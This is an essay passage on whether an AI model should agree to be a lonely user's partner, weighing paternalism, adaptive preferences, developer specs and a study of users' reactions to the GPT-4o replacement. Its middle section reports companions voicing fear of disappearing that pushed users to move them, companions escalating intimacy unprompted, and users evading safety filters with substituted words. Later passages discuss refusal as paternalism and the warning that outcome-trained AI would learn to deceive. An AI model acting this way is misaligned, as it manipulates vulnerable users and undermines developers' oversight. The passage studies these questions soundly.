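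The most obvious way for the developer to discount Daniel's wish is to have the assistant refuse when he asks. This interferes less than a ban would, since he can find an AI partner elsewhere. People also turn each other down all the time without being paternalistic. A barman who won't go home with a customer is only deciding how to spend his own evening. The assistant has no time of its own to protect, so whether its refusal is paternalistic depends on the developer's reason. If the developer rules out reply A because nobody can guarantee that the assistant will always be there, the reason is honesty. That still allows reply C, the third reply from the proposed study of dinners, in which the assistant agrees to be Daniel's partner but tells him that it could change or disappear. If the developer also rules out C because it thinks Daniel would be better off without an AI partner, that is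 mild paternalism.

The developer could instead make B the default and let users change it. Many people never change a default, so this still influences them, but Daniel could overrule it with one sentence.

The developer could instead give Daniel whatever he asks for tonight and leave his click on A out of the next model's training data. He can argue with a refusal, but he would never know about this, so he couldn't object. But his click would also have affected what the assistant offers strangers, and nobody has a right to decide that. Leaving out the click may still show the least respect for his judgement, even though it interferes least with his evening.

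### Two kinds of respect

*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means treating a person as someone for whom it matters to live by her own convictions. A state violates it by forcing her to live otherwise. Secondary recognition respect means taking her seriously as an authority on her own good. A state can violate it by declaring that what she cares about most has no place in a good life, even if it leaves her free to do as she likes.

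Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences secures only the first kind. Nussbaum asks governments to provide capabilities and leaves people free not to use them, so nobody has to vote or make friends. But she also presents her list of capabilities as an account of what makes a life fully human. A citizen who has thought hard and sees no value in one of them learns that her state considers her mistaken about her own life. In later work Nussbaum offers the list as one that people with very different ideas of a good life could accept for political purposes, but Terlazzo thinks her treatment of adaptive preferences brings the problem back.

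Her argument depends on what it takes to have a capability. A child who can't read doesn't have the capability to read, even in a library, because she lacks what Nussbaum calls an internal capability. Terlazzo extends this to values. Someone who grew up thinking only of himself, and wholeheartedly accepts that outlook, isn't really able to care about others, however many people he meets. If so, an adaptive preference is a failure to value something on the list, and a person can lose it only by coming to value that thing.

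Suppose a man grows up without friends and decides that friendship is worthless. He then spends five years among kind people, thinks it over and still believes it. On the account that Terlazzo attributes to Nussbaum, his preference remains adaptive. If the definition requires deprivation, a man who holds the same opinion but has always had friends counts as an authority on his own life, while the first man doesn't, because of a deprivation he didn't choose.

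Terlazzo would call a preference adaptive only if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after careful reflection in better circumstances. This test resembles Khader's third condition without her requirement of harm. A list like Nussbaum's would then be useful only as a guide to what commonly stops people from working out what they want. Lack of company could be one such obstacle, but if a man had plenty of company and still wanted an AI partner, his own judgment would be final.

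Terlazzo directs her criticism at states. Individuals may think each other wrong about how to live, but a state has obligations to all its citizens. A technology company falls between the two. Daniel can stop using its assistant more easily than he can leave his country, and the company can't fine him. But if it trains its assistant to tell lonely people that their wish is bad for them, far more people will hear that judgment from it than would hear it from any one neighbour.

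Her distinction matters even more for training data. A developer that discarded lonely users' clicks on A and kept everyone else's would treat the lonely users' clicks as Nussbaum treats habitual preferences for going without something on her list. It would also create a class of users who couldn't influence the product. The developer could avoid this by excluding ratings because of the kind of reply rather than the kind of person who likes it. It could leave out everyone's ratings of replies that promise lifelong devotion, and decide in some other way whether to allow such promises.

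### Deciding with the user

Khader also wants to avoid deciding for people, but she keeps the idea of flourishing. She calls her method deliberative perfectionism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an aid worker and the people she hopes to help work out together what a good life means for them, what stands in the way, and how to change their conditions.

Khader thinks this can work because deprived people still want much of what is good for them, and often resist their circumstances in ways that an aid worker can notice and build on. Daniel seems to be an example. He asks software to be his partner, but he also mentions a colleague, so he probably hasn't given up on people. Reply B asks about her, so it builds on something he brought up himself.

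A conversation with an assistant could meet some of Khader's conditions. The assistant can ask what Daniel hopes to get from a partner, and it is available when he is most likely to want to talk about it. But Daniel must also be able to change what the assistant is aiming for. If training has already made it steer everyone towards human company, explaining why he would rather stay in makes little difference.

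Khader's method also involves changing people's conditions, which an assistant can do only to a small extent. It can help Daniel word an invitation, but it can't provide a later bus for a widow who can't go out because the last one leaves at six. The company may also have an interest in the outcome, if it earns more when Daniel talks for longer. Months of conversation may also change his standards, so his agreement at the end doesn't show that he would have agreed at the start.

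A developer could meet more of the conditions if it deliberated with lonely people before training the assistant. It could invite people who have AI partners, people who have given them up and people who never wanted one, and let them help decide what the assistant does when a user asks for a partner. Their answer wouldn't suit everyone, but together they could change the aim, which Daniel can't do alone.

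Khader replies to the charge of paternalism that the person helps choose both the aim and the means. This reply works for people who want to flourish, but she admits that those who don't are difficult cases. The reviewer suggests pointing out that some adaptive preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. Daniel oppresses nobody by staying in, but his click may slightly increase the chance that other people get A. Protecting those people is a reason to discount his click, and it isn't paternalistic towards him.

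### What a good assistant would do

A developer could avoid some of these arguments by asking what a good assistant would do, instead of what Daniel wants or what is good for him. People already apply this kind of standard to human roles. A good accountant doesn't do everything a client asks, but she doesn't try to run his life either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards that suit their role and that everyone affected has agreed on.

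They point out that much of RLHF already works like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. A paid labeller who marks which of two replies is more truthful is applying a standard, and she may enjoy the other reply more. Daniel's app, by contrast, asked him which reply he preferred. A developer following the role-based approach could show raters his conversation and ask which reply a good assistant would give to someone in his position. Daniel could be one of the raters, and he might not choose A if asked that question.

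Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant is uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one situation carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know the best one. On their account, it sometimes puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people's values. This account gives an assistant reason not to lecture Daniel about friendship, but also not to treat one late-night request as his settled view.

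They also suggest that developers may need to give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Lonely users would then have more say than other users about replies like A, whereas discarding their clicks would give them less.

People may disagree, however, about what the assistant's role is. Many would accept that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't pose as anyone's spouse. But Daniel is asking it to be a companion instead, and a good companion might well say yes. Somebody has to decide whether he may change its role. The approach therefore replaces a dispute about Daniel's wellbeing with one about the assistant's role. This is an improvement because a company can publish a description of the role, and people can object to it before any user gets attached to the assistant.

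### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reply B fits this description well.

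*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between serving what people want now and serving what they want to want. A designer who considers only what people want now would hand a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. Anthropic's standard would protect the smoker, and it would protect Daniel if he wished he went out more. Like other tests of endorsement, it gives less protection to a man who has calmly given up on people.

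OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means helping people pursue what matters to them. The other values are supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves; care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected; minimising harm; and being honest and transparent. The update also adds guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone wants.

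OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

These values support different responses to Daniel. Faithfulness to his intent favours being his partner, unless his earlier messages suggest that what matters to him is human company. Supporting his agency could mean helping him ring his colleague or respecting the choice he has just made. Daniel's case is difficult, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec also describes how OpenAI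 wants its models to behave, which may not be how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, quotes the company's statement that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Taking a companion away

Turning down Daniel's first request is different from refusing someone who has had an AI partner for a year. Replika, for example, caused severe distress when it removed erotic role-play in 2023. Many people with AI partners were also upset on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and gave little warning.

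In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction by analysing 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, surveying 43 people, and interviewing 13 between October and December 2025. The forum's mood had been improving before the release but worsened afterwards. It dropped only slightly at first and then declined gradually, so other events may have contributed.

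People said that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, and that new safety features interrupted intimate conversations. One described a companion as "lobotomized", and another felt mocked for sharing too much. But one person was glad that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find an AI partner, and many had started by using AI for work or creative writing. Six said the AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and five had human partners. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and many of them considered this a key reason the relationship suited them. One called their relationship with the AI the most healing of their life.

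Some said the companion had made the first move, for example by suddenly calling them "wife". According to Lee and colleagues, major AI platforms now have policies against such behaviour, including a rule that models must not escalate emotional closeness unprompted. That rule could have prevented some of these relationships, but it wouldn't settle Daniel's case, because he is the one asking.

When their companions changed, people tried to get them back. Some repeated phrases that restored the old manner, and one wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering the safety features. Others copied their chat records to Claude, Grok or Gemini. Some companions produced messages about being afraid of disappearing, which probably encouraged users to move them. Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that restricting companionship is the best way to protect people. Their doubt is reasonable, but they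 recruited mainly through communities for people with AI partners. People who lost interest after the update were much less likely to take part, so the study can't show how many people would give up a companion if a company restricted it.

Users' distress at losing these relationships also doesn't show that the relationships were good for them, since giving up something harmful can hurt too. But withdrawal causes distress either way, which gives developers a reason to decide early. If the assistant declines Daniel's request tonight, he may be disappointed until the morning, but he may grieve if it agrees and the company changes its mind next year.

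A company that withdraws a companion could give people plenty of notice and let them keep their records. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happier ending might also help, and give the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a mate and left. An adult might find an invented farewell patronising, and would probably rather know the date the companion will be withdrawn.

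Declining to be someone's partner may not prevent attachment, either. Several people in the study by Lee and colleagues described a companion "calling them out" as a milestone that deepened the relationship, because disagreement made it seem more authentic. If the assistant gently challenges Daniel about his colleague, as in reply B, he might become more attached to it than if it had said yes.

### The case for leaving Daniel alone

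A defender of Daniel's choice can appeal to the harm principle, which allows interference with an adult only to prevent harm to others. Daniel's evenings harm nobody else, and the evidence that they harm him is thin. No trial has shown that spending time with an AI makes the most isolated people worse off. A developer who intervenes is guessing from averages, while Daniel knows how he felt before he had the assistant and how he feels now. Observers can also easily mistake an unfamiliar good life for a bad one, as outsiders do when they pity disabled people.

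Wrongly declining a request also harms some users more than others. A man with a dozen friends loses an amusement if he can't have an AI partner, but a housebound widow may lose the only conversation of her day. A company may also protect her for reasons other than her welfare. Some of the interviewees thought that safety features existed to shield companies from liability.

These are good reasons not to refuse someone's request because they are lonely. They are weaker reasons against making B the default, since the assistant has to answer somehow, and Daniel hasn't consented to a default based on other people's clicks any more than to one based on a written principle. They also don't justify the promise in reply A. A right to run one's own life doesn't include a right to be deceived, although a promise in a story wouldn't deceive Daniel if he knew it was a story.

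Honesty also limits what an assistant may do for a user's own good. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to train AI on how things turn out for people instead of on their approval. But they warn that an AI trained only on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because false confidence often helps. An assistant trained to improve Daniel's social life might tell him that his colleague obviously likes him. He might then ask her to lunch, and it might go well.

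Kazeev and Phan regard such paternalism as the counterpart of flattery, because it deceives people to improve outcomes, while flattery deceives them to win approval. They would forbid the assistant to lie, however much a lie might improve outcomes. The assistant could still choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor does. For example, if Daniel had mentioned that she once suggested lunch, the assistant could remind him of that.

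### If users go elsewhere

Even if declining is sometimes right, a developer may fear losing users to a product that complies. Kazeev and Phan consider this objection to their own proposal, which concerns AI in general. They reply first that a training method can be popular with companies without producing the assistants that sell best. Companies train on approval and then treat the resulting flattery as a defect, as OpenAI did in April 2025. They add that the market may change, because harm from flattering AI could create pressure for different norms and rules.

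The first reply is correct, but it doesn't show that lonely users would choose B. In the interviews, some people praised Grok for having fewer safety features even though they disliked its "frat-boy" manner. The second reply may prove right too late to help a company that is losing customers now. Still, commercial pressure doesn't always determine what companies do. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow mature content for adults who verified their age, but abandoned the plan in March 2026, reportedly in part because of concerns about AI companionship.

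The objection can also be made on ethical grounds, since Daniel may end up with something worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 lonely users ask for a partner. Over a year, Reply A causes each of them 1 unit of harm, Reply B causes none, and a less careful app causes 3.

| Policy | Users who leave for the other app | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 0 | 100 |
| Always give B | 20 | 60 |
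| Always give B | 40 | 120 |
| Always give C, at 0.5 units of harm each | 5 | 62.5 |

B does less harm than A only if fewer than a third of users leave. C does nearly as well as B does in its better case, and it doesn't depend on most users accepting a refusal. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a developer could measure how many users leave by testing the replies on randomly chosen groups.

But the existence of a worse app doesn't excuse A. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, A could harm Daniel even if it were better for him than both an empty evening and the rival app, because the developer could have given him C.

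### Which reply Daniel should get

The table applies the main positions to Daniel's request and to his click on A.

| Position | Reply tonight | What his click on A counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the preferences people state | A | As much as anyone else's |
| Satisfy informed preferences | C, or B if he would want that on reflection | Little, if he believed the promise |
| Nussbaum's list of capabilities | B, leaving him free to look elsewhere | Nothing, if he has only got used to having no friends |
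| Terlazzo's two kinds of respect | C, without judging his wish | More, if he still chooses A after a spell of company |
| Khader's deliberation | B, as the start of a discussion about what he wants | A reason to ask him and others like him why they chose it |
| Standards for the assistant's role | Whatever the people affected agree on | Some evidence about what they would accept |

Only the first position supports A. The main disagreement is between B and C, and the assistant can reduce it by starting with B, since one request late at night is weak evidence of what Daniel wants from his life. If he hears that the assistant can't promise to stay, thinks about it and asks again on another day, the assistant can then give C, which respects his choice without misleading him.

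A developer may reasonably decide that its assistant will never act as anyone's partner, but it should then apply the rule to everybody and tell people before they become attached. It shouldn't let the assistant accept the role for a man with a dozen friends and refuse it to Daniel because he is lonely, unless it has good evidence that C harms isolated people in particular, which no developer has yet.
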